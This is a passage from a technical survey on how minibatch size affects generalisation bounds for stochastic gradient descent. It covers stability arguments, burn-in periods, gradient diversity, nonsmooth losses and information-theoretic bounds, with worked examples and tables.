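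Another fair comparison stops every run at the same training loss, which removes most of the difference between batch sizes. Suppose each run stops when the formula guarantees an optimisation error of 0.0102. With a step size of 0.01, a batch of 50 needs 10,000 steps and a batch of 5,000 needs about 9,800, so the bound on the gap falls only from 0.004 to 0.0039. If the step size scales linearly with batch size, the larger batch needs 100 steps and the bound is again 0.004. Noise matters more for very small batches. With b = 1, the noise term alone is 0.01, so reaching an error of 0.02 takes 10,000 steps. A batch of 50 takes about 5,050, which roughly halves the bound on the gap.

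For a fixed number of epochs, even the noise term depends on η and b only through their ratio. Zhao and colleagues use C = Tb, the total number of gradients computed, to rewrite their bound as

(D²/C) · (b/η) + σ² · (η/b),

which is smallest at η/b = D/(σ√C). *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) arrives at the same pattern for SGD, with a best step size proportional to b and to one over the square root of the training budget. Adding the bound on the gap, 2G²E · η/b, favours a smaller ratio. In the worked case the optimisation bound alone is best at η/b = 0.0014, and the sum is best at about 0.0003. That means a step size of about 0.015 for a batch of 50 and 1.5 for a batch of 5,000, if the smoothness condition allows it. Until it doesn't, these bounds give no reason to prefer one batch size to another.

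The best ratio also depends on D, so a run that starts nearer to the minimum should use a larger batch for the same step size. Zhao and colleagues checked this on a quadratic problem with 10,000 data points and 100 parameters, with one pass over the data and 50 repetitions. The best batch size was almost proportional to 1/D and increased with the step size.

### How large a batch can be before it stops saving steps

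Lei and colleagues combine stability and optimisation in a single bound on the excess risk. Write F* for F(w*), the lowest achievable expected loss. For a nonnegative, smooth, convex loss, a start at zero and η ≤ 1/(2β), the average of the parameter vectors visited has an expected excess risk of at most a constant times

ηF*/b + ‖w*‖²/(ηT) + (F* + 1/(ηT))/c + (1 + c) η² (T/n² + 1/(nb)) (TF* + 1/η),

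where c is any positive number. The terms ηF*/b and ‖w*‖²/(ηT) come from the optimisation error, and they match the two terms in the bound of Zhao and colleagues, with F* in the role of the noise variance, since gradients are short where the loss is low. Everything containing c comes from stability.

If F* is at least 1/n, Lei and colleagues choose η = b/√(nF*), about n/b steps and c = √(nF*). The main terms then all have the same order, and the excess risk is at most a constant times √(F*/n), a bound that does not depend on the batch size b. Doubling the batch halves the number of steps, so the total work remains about one pass over the data.

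This is linear scaling once more, and it ends at the same obstacle. The chosen step size must not exceed 1/(2β), which means

b ≤ √(nF*)/(2β).

With n = 50,000, F* = 0.3 and β = 1, the limit is about 61, and training at that batch size takes about 800 steps instead of 50,000, ignoring the theorem's unspecified constants. With F* = 0.003, the limit is only 6, because a model that can fit the distribution well has less noise to average away and so gains less from a larger batch. The limit grows with the square root of n, so a hundred times as many examples allow a batch only ten times as large.

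In this theory, a batch above the limit weakens the guarantee only if training takes too few steps, which can happen when the number of epochs is fixed. With the step size at its cap of 1/(2β) and about 2β√(n/F*) steps, the formula gives the same order of risk for any larger b. In the example, training with b = 5,000 still takes about 800 steps, but they now require 80 epochs. If training stops after one epoch, it has taken only ten steps, and the term ‖w*‖²/(ηT) is about 80 times as large.

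When F* is below 1/n, Lei and colleagues get a risk of order 1/n with step size η = 1/(2β) and about n steps. In this case, a larger batch doesn't reduce the number of steps. For γ-strongly convex losses, the risk is of order 1/(γn), and a larger batch reduces the number of steps until the batch size b reaches about γn/log n. Beyond that, the number of steps stays near (log n)/γ.

The limit for convex losses has the same form as one already known for the optimisation error alone, so adding the generalisation gap to the analysis doesn't tighten it. *Generalization and Optimization of SGD with Lookahead* (2025) gives a similar analysis of Lookahead, which repeatedly runs several SGD steps and then moves only part of the way towards their endpoint. Its risk bound also improves when F* is small, and its stability bound has a term in 1/(nb), so larger batches again help stability.

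### Gradient diversity

The limit η ≤ 2/β uses the smoothness of the loss on a single example. An average over many different examples can be much less curved than any one of them, so it may tolerate a larger step. Yin, Pananjady and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Diversity*, measure how different the examples are by

Δ(w) = Σᵢ ‖∇f(w; zᵢ)‖² / ‖Σᵢ ∇f(w; zᵢ)‖²,

with both sums over the whole training set, and they take n · Δ(w) as a limit on the useful batch size.

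If all n gradients are identical, the numerator is n times the squared length of one gradient and the denominator is n² times that squared length. Then Δ = 1/n and the limit is 1, because a batch of any size contains the same information as a single example. If the gradients are orthogonal, the squared length of their sum equals the sum of their squared lengths, so Δ = 1 and the limit is n. The four gradients −2, 0, 4 and 6 from the earlier example give Δ = 56/64 and a limit of 3.5. The limit always equals 1 plus the noise variance divided by the squared length of the full gradient, here 1 + 10/4, so diversity is another way to express how noisy a single gradient is.

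Yin and colleagues add up the gradients in a batch instead of averaging them. Their step size is s = η/b, so keeping s fixed as the batch grows is linear scaling of η. The sum of b identical gradients is b times as long as a single gradient, while the sum of b orthogonal gradients of equal length is only √b times as long, so identical gradients are far more likely to make the step overshoot. If b ≤ 1 + δnΔ(w) at every point that training can reach, and SGD with b = 1 reaches an error of ε after N gradient evaluations, then minibatch SGD with the same s reaches an error of (1 + δ/2)ε after the same N. Yin and colleagues also construct a strongly convex problem on which exceeding this limit on b increases the error by a factor of order 1 + δ, so no analysis could rule out the increase for all problems.

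These results concern the training loss. For stability, the authors replace each gradient in the formula by the difference between its values at two parameter vectors, ∇f(w; zᵢ) − ∇f(w′; zᵢ). Let B̄ be n times the smallest resulting ratio over all pairs w ≠ w′. For convex, smooth and Lipschitz losses and b > 1, their theorem requires

s ≤ 2 / (β · (1 + 1/(n − 1) + (b − 1)/B̄)),

and it then bounds the difference in loss, averaged over the position of the replaced example, by 2sG²N/n. On paper this looks like the bound of Hardt and colleagues with a different limit on the step size. But N, which Yin and colleagues write as T, counts gradient evaluations, not steps. Substituting s = η/b and N = bT gives 2G²ηT/n, the same convex bound as before.

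The condition on the step size is new. If B̄ = 1, as for identical examples, it reduces to almost exactly η ≤ 2/β. If B̄ is much larger than b, it permits a step size of nearly 2b/β. In the case with β = 20, linear scaling from a batch of 50 stopped at b = 500, but a B̄ just above 10 is enough to extend it to b = 5,000. For linear models with random features, B̄ grows at least in proportion to the number of features, with high probability.

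But B̄ depends on the random training set, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee if the condition fails. Yin and colleagues allow for a probability p of failure by adding 2sG²Np to the bound, a term that isn't divided by n. In the worked case 2sG²N is 200, so even p = 0.001 adds 0.2 to a bound of 0.004. Lei and colleagues also object that the bound becomes vacuous unless p is very small.

The paper's stability test used a convolutional network, to which the convex theorem doesn't apply. It compared training runs on two versions of CIFAR-10 that differed in one image, measuring the distance between the final parameter vectors relative to their lengths. The distance grew with the batch size, so training was less stable with larger batches by this measure.

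### Enlarging the batch during training

Near a minimum the full gradient shrinks, but the gradients of individual examples usually don't, so diversity rises and larger batches become useful. The bound of Zhao and colleagues also favours larger batches later in training, since D shrinks as training proceeds. They therefore propose a schedule that keeps the step size fixed and multiplies the batch size by a constant factor at certain epochs, instead of dividing the step size by that factor as is usual. Both schedules change η/b by the same amount. In the convex bound, a stage of Eₛ epochs with step size ηₛ and batch size bₛ contributes 2G²Eₛ · ηₛ/bₛ, so the two schedules have the same guarantee on the gap.

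Zhao and colleagues prove a related result without convexity. They assume that the squared length of the full gradient is at least proportional to the optimisation error, which rules out poor solutions where training could come to rest, and they add a penalty for moving far from the start of each stage. To reach a training error of ε, their schedule computes about as many gradients as the usual one, of order 1/ε, but the number of updates grows only like log(1/ε). The uniform stability bound has the form

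C/n + (K/n) · C^(q/(q+1)),

where C is the number of gradients computed in the last stage, which is proportional to the total because the stages grow geometrically. K and q don't depend on the batch size. Stability therefore depends on total computation, but only because the theorem ties the step size to the batch size in every stage.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the schedule trained a 50-layer network in 160,000 updates instead of 450,000, with test accuracy of 75.87% instead of 75.85%. The stability bound can't explain that result because it assumes losses between 0 and 1, and its first term exceeds 1 once the last stage is longer than one epoch.

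## Nonconvex and nonsmooth losses: proofs in which the batch size matters

For a nonconvex loss, two training runs whose datasets differ in one example can move further apart even on a step where both use the same examples. The standard proof therefore uses the early part of training, before the differing example first appears. A larger batch makes that part shorter, which is how the batch size enters stability bounds for neural networks.

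### Why the first steps matter most

Hardt and colleagues keep the growth factor of 1 + βηₜ per shared step in check with step sizes of at most c/t, and write q = βc. Since 1 + x ≤ eˣ, the steps after step t multiply a distance by at most

exp(q/(t + 1) + … + q/T) ≤ (T/t)^q.

With q = 0.5 and T = 10,000, a push at step 1 can grow a hundredfold by the end of training, while a push at step 100 can grow only tenfold. The early pushes also start out largest, because the step size c/t falls as t increases.

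If the changed example doesn't appear in the first t₀ steps, the two runs are still identical at that point and the most damaging pushes never happen. Hardt and colleagues call this a burn-in period. For b = 1, the chance that the changed example has appeared by step t₀ is at most t₀/n. If it has appeared, they bound the difference in loss between the two final models by 1, the largest possible difference because they assume a loss between 0 and 1.

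### The burn-in argument with batches

Hardt and colleagues prove their theorem only for b = 1. The extension below is a new, unpublished derivation that follows their proof. It assumes sampling with replacement, step sizes ηₜ ≤ c/t, and a G-Lipschitz, β-smooth loss with values in [0, 1].

1. The first t₀ steps make b·t₀ draws, and each picks the changed example with probability 1/n. The chance that at least one does so is at most b·t₀/n. This case adds at most b·t₀/n to the expected difference in loss.
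2. In the other case, the distance is still zero after t₀ steps. As in the convex proof, the αₜ appearances of the changed example at a later step t add at most (ηₜ/b) · αₜ · 2G to the distance. The shared examples now contribute a growth factor as well, so δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + βηₜ)δₜ + (ηₜ/b) · αₜ · 2G.
3. Later draws don't depend on earlier ones, so the mean of αₜ is b/n and the batch size cancels, as it does for smooth convex losses: E[δₜ₊₁] ≤ (1 + q/t) E[δₜ] + 2cG/(nt).
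4. A push at step t grows by at most (T/t)^q. Adding up the pushes after t₀ gives E[δ_T] ≤ (2cG/n) · T^q · Σ t^(−q−1). The sum is at most t₀^(−q)/q, and c/q = 1/β, so E[δ_T] ≤ (2G/(βn)) · (T/t₀)^q.
5. Multiplying by G gives a bound on the difference in loss.

Together, the two cases give

ε ≤ b·t₀/n + (2G²/(βn)) · (T/t₀)^q.

A longer burn-in makes an early appearance more likely but leaves less time for later pushes to grow. The best compromise is t₀ = (2cG²T^q/b)^(1/(q+1)), and the bound becomes

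ε ≤ (1 + 1/q) · (2cG²)^(1/(q+1)) · (bT)^(q/(q+1)) / n.

For b = 1 this is the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, except that their bound has n − 1 in the denominator. For larger batches, b and T appear only as the product bT, the number of gradients computed. The bound therefore rises with b when the number of steps is fixed, and stays the same when the number of epochs is fixed.

The formula holds only if t₀ lies between 1 and T, apart from rounding to a whole number. The product b·t₀ must also stay below n, since otherwise the bound exceeds 1 and is empty. The lower limit on t₀ matters most in practice, because it requires b ≤ 2cG²T^q. For larger batches the ideal burn-in would be shorter than one step, and it is better to do without one. Running the same recursion from the first step gives

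ε ≤ (1 + 1/q) · 2cG² · T^q / n,

which doesn't contain b. The two formulas agree exactly at b = 2cG²T^q.

The table shows the smaller of the two bounds for n = 50,000, G = β = 1 and c = 0.5, so that q = 0.5.

| Batch size | Best burn-in for 10,000 steps | Bound after 10,000 steps | Steps in ten epochs | Bound after ten epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 | 0.0013 | 500,000 | 0.0048 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.0028 | 50,000 | 0.0048 |
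| 50 | 1.6 | 0.0048 | 10,000 | 0.0048 |
| 5,000 | none | 0.0060 | 100 | 0.0006 |

At a fixed number of steps, the bound rises with the batch size until b = 100 and then stays constant. The bound for a batch size of one is about 4.6 times smaller than for a very large batch, and the entire difference comes from a burn-in of about 21 steps out of 10,000.

The values in the last column are equal because η/b after a given number of epochs is the same for every batch size. After e epochs, a run has taken t = en/b steps, so its step size is η = c/t = cb/(en). A c/t schedule therefore already scales the step size linearly with batch size. Multiplying c by the same factor as b would apply this scaling twice and also raise q. For ten epochs, going from b = 50 to b = 100 and from c = 0.5 to c = 1 increases the bound from 0.0048 to 0.04. With b = 5,000, ten epochs take only 100 steps, so distances have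 less time to grow and the bound without a burn-in is smaller.

The batch size affects this bound only through step 1, which counts any appearance of the changed example during the burn-in as a complete failure, even though the example has a weight of only 1/b in its batch. From step 2 onwards, the proof includes this weight and the batch size cancels. The proof therefore gives a stronger guarantee for small batches, but it doesn't show that the generalisation gap itself grows with b.

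### Bounds without a batch size, and an open lower bound

Nikolakakis and colleagues do without the burn-in altogether. Their nonconvex theorem covers the same schedules as their convex one and rests on the same count of replacements. The expected gap is at most

(2G²/n) Σ ηₜ · (1 + βηₜ₊₁) ⋯ (1 + βη_T).

For step sizes of at most c/t with q < 1, this gives the formula above that does not contain b, apart from an extra factor of at most e^q. The theorem does not require an upper limit on the loss, but its bound grows like T^q instead of T^(q/(q+1)). For q = 0.5, this is the square root of T instead of the cube root. Lei and colleagues prove a similar bound without b for minibatch SGD, with the training loss over the course of training replacing the Lipschitz constant.

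To find out whether small batches really have an advantage, one would need a lower bound on the gap that rises with b. Nikolakakis and colleagues listed even a lower bound that ignores b as an open problem in 2023 for losses that are Lipschitz, smooth and nonconvex. They do prove one for the wider class of smooth losses that need not be Lipschitz. With ηₜ = q/(βt) and q ≤ 1, every schedule has a worst-case gap of at least

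((T + 1)^(log(1+q)) − 1)/(2n),

where log is the natural logarithm. For every positive q, log(1 + q) is larger than q/(q + 1). This lower bound therefore eventually overtakes the burn-in bound, even for a batch of one. The two results don't conflict, because the burn-in argument requires a bounded and Lipschitz loss. But they do show that its better power of T depends on those assumptions, and not just on how rarely a small batch contains a given example.

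For full-batch gradient descent on the same wide class, earlier work gives an upper bound of order T^q · √(log T)/n. When q is small, log(1 + q) is close to q (0.095 for q = 0.1), so full-batch descent comes close to the best possible worst-case gap. Nikolakakis and colleagues leave open whether random small batches do as well.

### A claim that larger batches generalise worse

*Unveiling the Power of Multiple Gossip Steps*, by Li and colleagues, draws a much firmer conclusion from the burn-in argument, namely that larger batches degrade generalisation. The paper studies decentralised SGD in which each machine has its own n examples and neighbouring machines average their parameters several times per update (the gossip steps). The conclusion about batch size comes from an appendix that extends the analysis from single examples to batches.

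The appendix changes three things in the one-example proof. The update averages b gradients, the gradient noise has variance σ²/b, and the chance that the changed example has appeared by step t₀ is b·t₀/n instead of t₀/n. The resulting bound has one term that grows like b and a second that grows like b^((2q+2)/(2q+3)). The second term also contains the size of the final gradients, which includes a noise part that falls like 1/b.

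None of these changes alters the recursion for the distance between the runs, which still gives the changed example the full weight it has in a batch of one, although its weight in a batch of size b is only 1/b. The proof tracks the squared distance. With the correct weight, the example's squared contribution would be 1/b² as large and b times as likely to occur, so on average it would be 1/b as large.

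Repeating the minimisation over t₀ with this factor changes the powers of b to 2q/(2q + 3) and 2q/(2q + 2). T already has these powers in the published bound, so b and T again appear only as the product bT, except in the gradient term. For q = 0.5 and a fixed number of steps, making the batch a hundred times as large raises the two published terms by factors of about 32 and 100, but the corrected terms by only about 3.2 and 4.6. For a fixed number of epochs, the corrected terms don't rise. Neither this correction nor the derivation for ordinary minibatch SGD is a published result. The one-example proof also assumes that T − t₀ − 1 is smaller than n, which limits it to roughly one pass over each machine's data.

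Li and colleagues also trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with different batch sizes b. After 300 communication rounds with one gossip step each, test accuracy was 16.08% for b = 16, 21.75% for b = 32, 28.38% for b = 64 and 30.39% for b = 96. With ten gossip steps per round, accuracy rose from 18.95% for b = 16 to 29.66% for b = 96.

These numbers can't show whether larger batches generalise worse, because that claim concerns the gap between training and test accuracy, and the table gives no training accuracy. With the number of rounds fixed, the runs with b = 96 had processed six times as many examples as those with b = 16, which is enough to explain their higher accuracy without any difference in stability.

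The appendix adds that training with large batches tends to end in sharp minima, and presents this as agreeing with the theorem. But that is a different mechanism, and the proof does not depend on sharpness.

### Slower decay, flatter starts and an added condition

Several papers try to relax either the 1/t schedule or the growth factor. Ma and colleagues do so for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number a > 0 multiplies the output by a^H for some fixed H. Networks built from ReLU units and linear layers have this property. In Ma and colleagues' construction, H is the number of layers whose weights are not normalised.

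A two-class classifier uses only the sign of its output, which doesn't change when the weights are rescaled. Ma and colleagues therefore follow only the direction of the weight vector, w/‖w‖, and measure both training loss and expected loss on vectors of length 1. A step of size η changes the direction as a step of size η‖w‖^(H−2) would on the unit sphere, so the latter is the effective step size. Their loss function favours small outputs, so the weights shrink during training. If ‖w‖ falls like 1/√t, an effective step size of order 1/t corresponds to an actual one of order t^((H−4)/2). For H = 3, this is 1/√t, the schedule that trained faster in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

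The effective step size is the one that matters for stability, so the burn-in argument goes through and gives a bound proportional to T^(m/(m+1))/n. Here m plays the part of q:

m = (4a₀/s) · (M + β/H),

where s is the lowest expected loss that any direction can achieve, M is the largest loss on a single example, and a₀ ≥ 1 depends on the step size. Since M is at least s, m is always larger than 4 and the power of T is above 0.8. With the constants from an example in the paper, m is about 34 and the power is 0.97, so the bound grows almost in proportion to the number of steps.

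The theorem also assumes that the training loss never falls below s/2, where s is positive because some labels are wrong. This excludes large networks that fit even the wrong labels. No theorem could prove a vanishing gap for these networks, because a training loss below s/2 implies a gap of at least s/2. A second theorem drops the Lipschitz condition and again uses a burn-in.

Ma and colleagues use one example per step, so b does not appear in their bounds. Counting appearances as before suggests that bT would replace T. This isn't a proof, because the effective step size depends on how quickly the weights shrink, which may also change with the batch size.

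*Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kuzborskij and Lampert, 2018) changes the growth factor instead. For a single pass with b = 1, it replaces the worst-case constant β in the exponent with the average curvature of the loss at the starting point, plus a correction for noise and initial loss. Training is then more stable when it starts in a flat region with low loss. But the steps must be tiny, since with β = 1 and T = 50,000, c can be at most about 0.0005.

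Lei and colleagues add the condition that Zhao and colleagues used for their growing batches, known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Here the squared length of the full gradient must be at least 2μ times the optimisation error, for some μ > 0. They cite proofs that it holds for shallow networks and for deep linear ones. Under this condition and with steps of order 1/(μt), the excess risk is of order 1/(μn) after about

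max(√n/μ, n/(bμ²))

steps. With n = 50,000 and μ = 0.5, and ignoring constants, that is 200,000 steps for b = 1 and about 450 for b = 450. Larger batches don't reduce the number any further. The batch size affects how soon training reaches the guarantee, as in the convex case, but the guarantee itself is the same.

### Losses with kinks

ReLU networks have losses that are nonsmooth as well as nonconvex. Most of what theorists know about the effect of kinks comes from losses that are convex and Lipschitz but not smooth, such as |w|. If two runs are at w = 0.001 and w′ = −0.001 and both take a step of size 0.1 on |w|, their gradients are 1 and −1, so they move to −0.099 and 0.099. The distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.198 in one step.

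Convexity still limits the damage. The difference g between the two gradients satisfies ⟨g, w − w′⟩ ≥ 0, so

δₜ₊₁² ≤ δₜ² + η²‖g‖² ≤ δₜ² + 4η²G².

Once the runs differ at all, T shared steps can move them about 2Gη√T apart, whereas for smooth convex losses the shared steps add no distance.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, proved sharp upper and lower bounds on uniform stability for several forms of SGD and for full-batch descent, and showed that kinks can make both inherently less stable. Lei and colleagues quote a lower bound for SGD on such losses of order

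min(1, T/n) · η√T + ηT/n.

The factor min(1, T/n) reflects the first encounter once more, since kinks can't separate identical runs. The same reasoning extends to batches. The chance that the changed example has appeared at all is at most min(1, bT/n), and its own pushes average out to a term without b, which gives

ε ≤ min(1, bT/n) · 2G²η√T + 4G²ηT/n.

With n = 50,000, G = 1, η = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 0.0013 for b = 1 and 0.063 for any batch of 50 or more. The smooth bound would be 0.00004 in all these cases. At a fixed number of steps, the batch size strongly affects the bound, but only during the first epoch, because min(1, bT/n) equals 1 for every b after that.

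### One pass against many

Uniform stability can't explain why a single pass of SGD works on these losses, because with the usual step size of order 1/√n and T = n, the term η√T is of order 1. The classical guarantee instead relies on each gradient being an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss F, which holds as long as no example repeats. Optimisation theory then applies directly to F and gives an excess risk of order 1/√n, without bounding the generalisation gap.

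The gap between the training loss and the expected loss can be large. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove that after one pass it can be of order η√n, which at the usual step size stays constant as the data set grows, even though the expected loss is close to the best possible.

Full-batch descent has no such protection, since every step after the first reuses all the data. In *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, Amir, Koren and Livni (2021) show that SGD needs of order 1/ε² steps to reach an excess risk of at most ε, which here is a target and not a measure of stability. On a convex problem that they construct, full-batch descent can overfit badly after the same number of steps, and needs of order 1/ε⁴ to do as well as SGD. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants,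 SGD needs 10,000 steps and full-batch descent needs 100 million, each of which also requires computing n gradients. Adding a regularisation term to the training loss makes essentially no difference.

The stability bound explains the fourth power. Full-batch descent has an optimisation error of order 1/(ηT) and a stability term of order η√T. If both are at most ε, their product 1/√T is at most ε², so T is at least 1/ε⁴. The step size then has to be about ε³, compared with about ε for SGD. Amir and colleagues cite Bassily and colleagues for the proof that this many steps are also enough.

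The comparison changes two things at once, because full-batch descent uses more examples per step and also uses each example in every step. A single pass with larger batches changes only the first of these, because every batch is still fresh and its gradient is still an unbiased estimate of the gradient of F. Such a run can do worse than SGD with b = 1, but from too little optimisation rather than overfitting. It takes only n/b steps, and Lei and colleagues note that larger batches don't reduce the number of steps needed for nonsmooth losses. With n = 50,000, the guarantee worsens from about 0.0045 for b = 1 to about 0.032 for b = 50, again ignoring constants.

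Vansover-Hager and colleagues vary the reuse of data while leaving the algorithm as it is. They show that from the second pass onwards, the worst-case loss of SGD on new data is of order

1/(ηT) + η√T.

This is the same expression as for full-batch descent. At the step size that is best for one pass, a single additional pass can raise the excess risk from order 1/√n to a constant. To get back to 1/√n with many passes, SGD with b = 1 would need a much smaller step size and about n² steps, or n passes over the data. Full-batch descent needs as many steps. In these worst cases, the gap between small-batch and full-batch training therefore comes from reusing data, and small batches lose their advantage as soon as they begin to repeat examples. Reusing data has a far smaller effect for smooth convex losses. With n = 50,000, G = 1 and η = 1/√n, the stability bound after two passes is about 0.018.

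Sekhari, Sridharan and Kale (2021), in *SGD: The Role of Implicit Regularization, Batch-Size and Multiple Epochs*, study a setting in which F is convex but the loss on a single example need not be. On one of their problems, full-batch descent has an excess risk of at least order n^(−5/12), up to logarithmic factors, for any step size and number of steps. One pass of SGD achieves n^(−1/2). The natural explanation is again that full-batch descent reuses examples. Fresh examples give unbiased gradients of F, which is convex, whereas the training loss that full-batch descent follows may not be convex. But reuse isn't always harmful. The paper also describes a multi-pass version of SGD that is at least as good as a single pass in the worst case and much better on some problems.

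These separations matter less for real networks the more specialised their constructions are. *Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)* (Amir, Carmon and colleagues, 2021) extends the separation to other methods that use only the full gradient. Nikolakakis and colleagues object that this construction and that of Amir, Koren and Livni both need at least about 2ⁿ parameters, a number with some 15,000 digits when n = 50,000.

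A simple example shows where such a number comes from. Suppose that the loss on each example penalises movement along a random half of the coordinates. The probability that none of the n training examples penalises a given coordinate is 2⁻ⁿ, so there must be about 2ⁿ coordinates before such a coordinate is likely to exist. Moving along it doesn't increase the training loss, but does increase the loss on half of all new examples. The full gradient combines information from all the training examples, so it can reveal such a coordinate from the first step, while the gradient on a single fresh example can't.

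The separation can disappear on narrower classes of problems. Nikolakakis and colleagues cite a proof that full-batch descent is optimal for generalised linear models, even when the loss has kinks. In these models, the loss depends on the parameters only through a weighted sum of the inputs.

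## Bounds in which gradient noise helps

Noise can tighten a bound when the proof compares the distributions of models trained on S and on S′, instead of paired runs, because noise makes the two distributions overlap. However, only some of these bounds include the noise from small batches in this benefit.

### Measuring the overlap

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution Q with density q is from a distribution P with density p:

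KL(Q‖P) = E[log(q(w)/p(w))], with w drawn from Q.

It is zero when the two are identical and infinite when Q can produce values that P can't. The mutual information I(W; S) between the trained model W and its training set S is an average KL divergence. It compares the distribution of W for a given S with the distribution of W over all possible training sets. If the loss lies between 0 and 1,

|expected gap| ≤ √(I(W; S)/(2n)).

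Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, credit this result to Russo and Zou and to Xu and Raginsky. I is 0 for a model that ignores its data and n log 2 for a model that memorises n fair coin flips, so the memorising model's bound is 0.59 however large n is.

Two data sets that differ in one example each give a distribution over final models. If both distributions are Gaussian with standard deviation s and means δ apart, the KL divergence between them is δ²/(2s²). For losses between 0 and 1, the average losses under the two distributions differ by at most √(KL/2), which is δ/(2s). In the earlier worked case, changing one example gave δ = 0.0004, so the bound is 0.0002/s.

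| Spread s | KL divergence | Observer guesses correctly | Bound on the difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00004 | 50 | almost always | none below 1 |
| 0.0004 | 0.5 | 69% | 0.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.00005 | 50.2% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.00000008 | 50.01% | 0.0002 |

Uniform stability compares these average losses, so the last column is a stability bound. With s = 1, the bound is half the 0.0004 that the shared-draws proof gives for G = 1, and it doesn't require a Lipschitz loss.

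### Why batch noise is hard to credit

Batch noise isn't Gaussian, and its possible values depend on the data. With the four gradients from before (−2, 0, 4 and 6), b = 1, a start at zero and a step size of 0.1, one step leads to 0.2, 0, −0.4 or −0.6. If an example with gradient 10 replaces the one with gradient 6, the step can lead to −1 but no longer to −0.6. An observer who sees −0.6 or −1 can tell which data set was used, so the KL divergence between the two distributions of outcomes is infinite even though the noise is large.

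SGD run from a fixed starting point for a finite number of steps can end at only finitely many points. Changing one training example usually moves the end point of every run that used it, so the end points before and after the change are guaranteed to overlap only for runs that never draw that example. When sampling with replacement, these are about 37% of runs after one epoch and 0.005% after ten.

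For this reason, as *Generalization Bounds for Gradient Methods via Discrete and Continuous Prior* (2022) explains, most related work either analyses training with continuous noise or adds Gaussian noise to the final parameters. Another approach is to measure the randomness in the order of the examples instead of in the parameters. In *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), London compares the distribution over sampling orders with a uniform one. For ordinary uniform sampling, the divergence is zero because the order doesn't depend on the data, and the bound is of order 1/√n. But the proof still needs a stability bound on the effect of changing an example, so it doesn't show that noisier gradients help.

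### Training with added Gaussian noise

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds Gaussian noise of variance ρ² to every parameter at every step:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηgₜ + noise,

where gₜ is the batch gradient. Given the current parameters and the batch, the next position is a Gaussian centred on wₜ − ηgₜ. The proof compares it with a Gaussian centred on wₜ − η∇F(wₜ), which doesn't depend on the training set. The divergence between them is η²‖gₜ − ∇F(wₜ)‖²/(2ρ²). Divergences add up over the steps, so for losses between 0 and 1 the result of Neu and colleagues is

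gap ≤ √((1/(4n)) Σ (η²/ρ²) Vₜ),

where Vₜ is the average of ‖gₜ − ∇F(wₜ)‖². During the first pass over the data Vₜ equals σ²/b, where σ² is now the variance of a single example's gradient around ∇F. One epoch takes n/b steps, which gives

gap ≤ ησ/(2bρ).

The bound decreases as the added noise ρ grows. It increases with the gradient noise σ because a batch gradient far from ∇F carries more information about the examples in the batch. The bound is therefore smaller for larger batches at a fixed step size, and scaling the step size linearly with batch size leaves it unchanged if ρ stays the same.

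Random sampling can still help if the added noise hides which examples were in the batch. The following calculation is a sketch and not a published theorem. The changed example is in the batch with probability b/n and then shifts the next position by at most 2ηG/b. If the observer knows the batches, the average divergence per step is at most

(b/n) · (2ηG/b)²/(2ρ²) = 2η²G²/(nbρ²).

If ρ is much larger than the shift, an observer who doesn't know the batches can hardly tell whether the example took part. Only the average shift of 2ηG/n then matters, and the divergence per step is about

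(2ηG/n)²/(2ρ²) = 2η²G²/(n²ρ²).

The batch size cancels, as it did for smooth convex losses. Uncertainty about the batch reduces the divergence by a factor of n/b, which helps small batches most, but only enough to give them the same bound as large ones.

*Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning* (2017) gives two bounds. The first, based on stability, shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The second is of order 1/√n but hardly depends on a uniform Lipschitz constant. It uses the squared gradient norms along the training path, weighted by the step sizes. With weight decay, the contribution of early steps to this bound also fades.

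SGLD pays for these guarantees with a higher training loss, since the added noise keeps disturbing the parameters.

### Noise that exists only in the proof

Neu and colleagues avoid this cost by leaving SGD unchanged and adding the Gaussian noise only in the proof.

1. Ordinary SGD produces the parameters wₜ. The proof defines a second path that takes the same steps but also adds noise of variance ρ² to each parameter at every step. Its gradients still come from the original wₜ, so the second path is wₜ plus the accumulated noise. After T steps the accumulated variance is s² = Tρ².
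2. The proof bounds the information in the final noisy parameters. Each step contributes Vₜ, as for SGLD, and a second term Γₜ, the average squared change in ∇F when the accumulated noise moves wₜ. This term appears because the noisy position doesn't determine where SGD computed its gradient.
3. The proof then returns to the real model. The cost is the difference between the effect of the noise on the training loss and its effect on the expected loss. It is small if both are flat around the final parameters.

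For losses between 0 and 1 this gives

gap ≤ √((1/n) Σ (η²/ρ²)(Vₜ + Γₜ)) + sensitivity of the final loss.

(The printed theorem has the sensitivity inside the root, but the proof puts it outside.)

Suppose that the loss is β-smooth with d parameters, that the step size is constant and that training makes one pass over the data. With τ = ηT, the bound becomes

gap ≤ √((τ²/n) · (σ²/(bs²) + β²d/2)) + βds².

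The batch size appears only in σ²/(bs²), the contribution of gradient variance. The other two terms depend on it only through τ and the choice of s. More virtual noise reduces the first term and increases the last. The bound holds for every fixed s, so s can take its best value for each batch size. With n = 50,000 and d = β = σ = τ = 1, linear scaling gives:

| Batch size | Steps | Step size | Bound with virtual noise |
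|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.00002 | 0.051 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.014 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.0047 |

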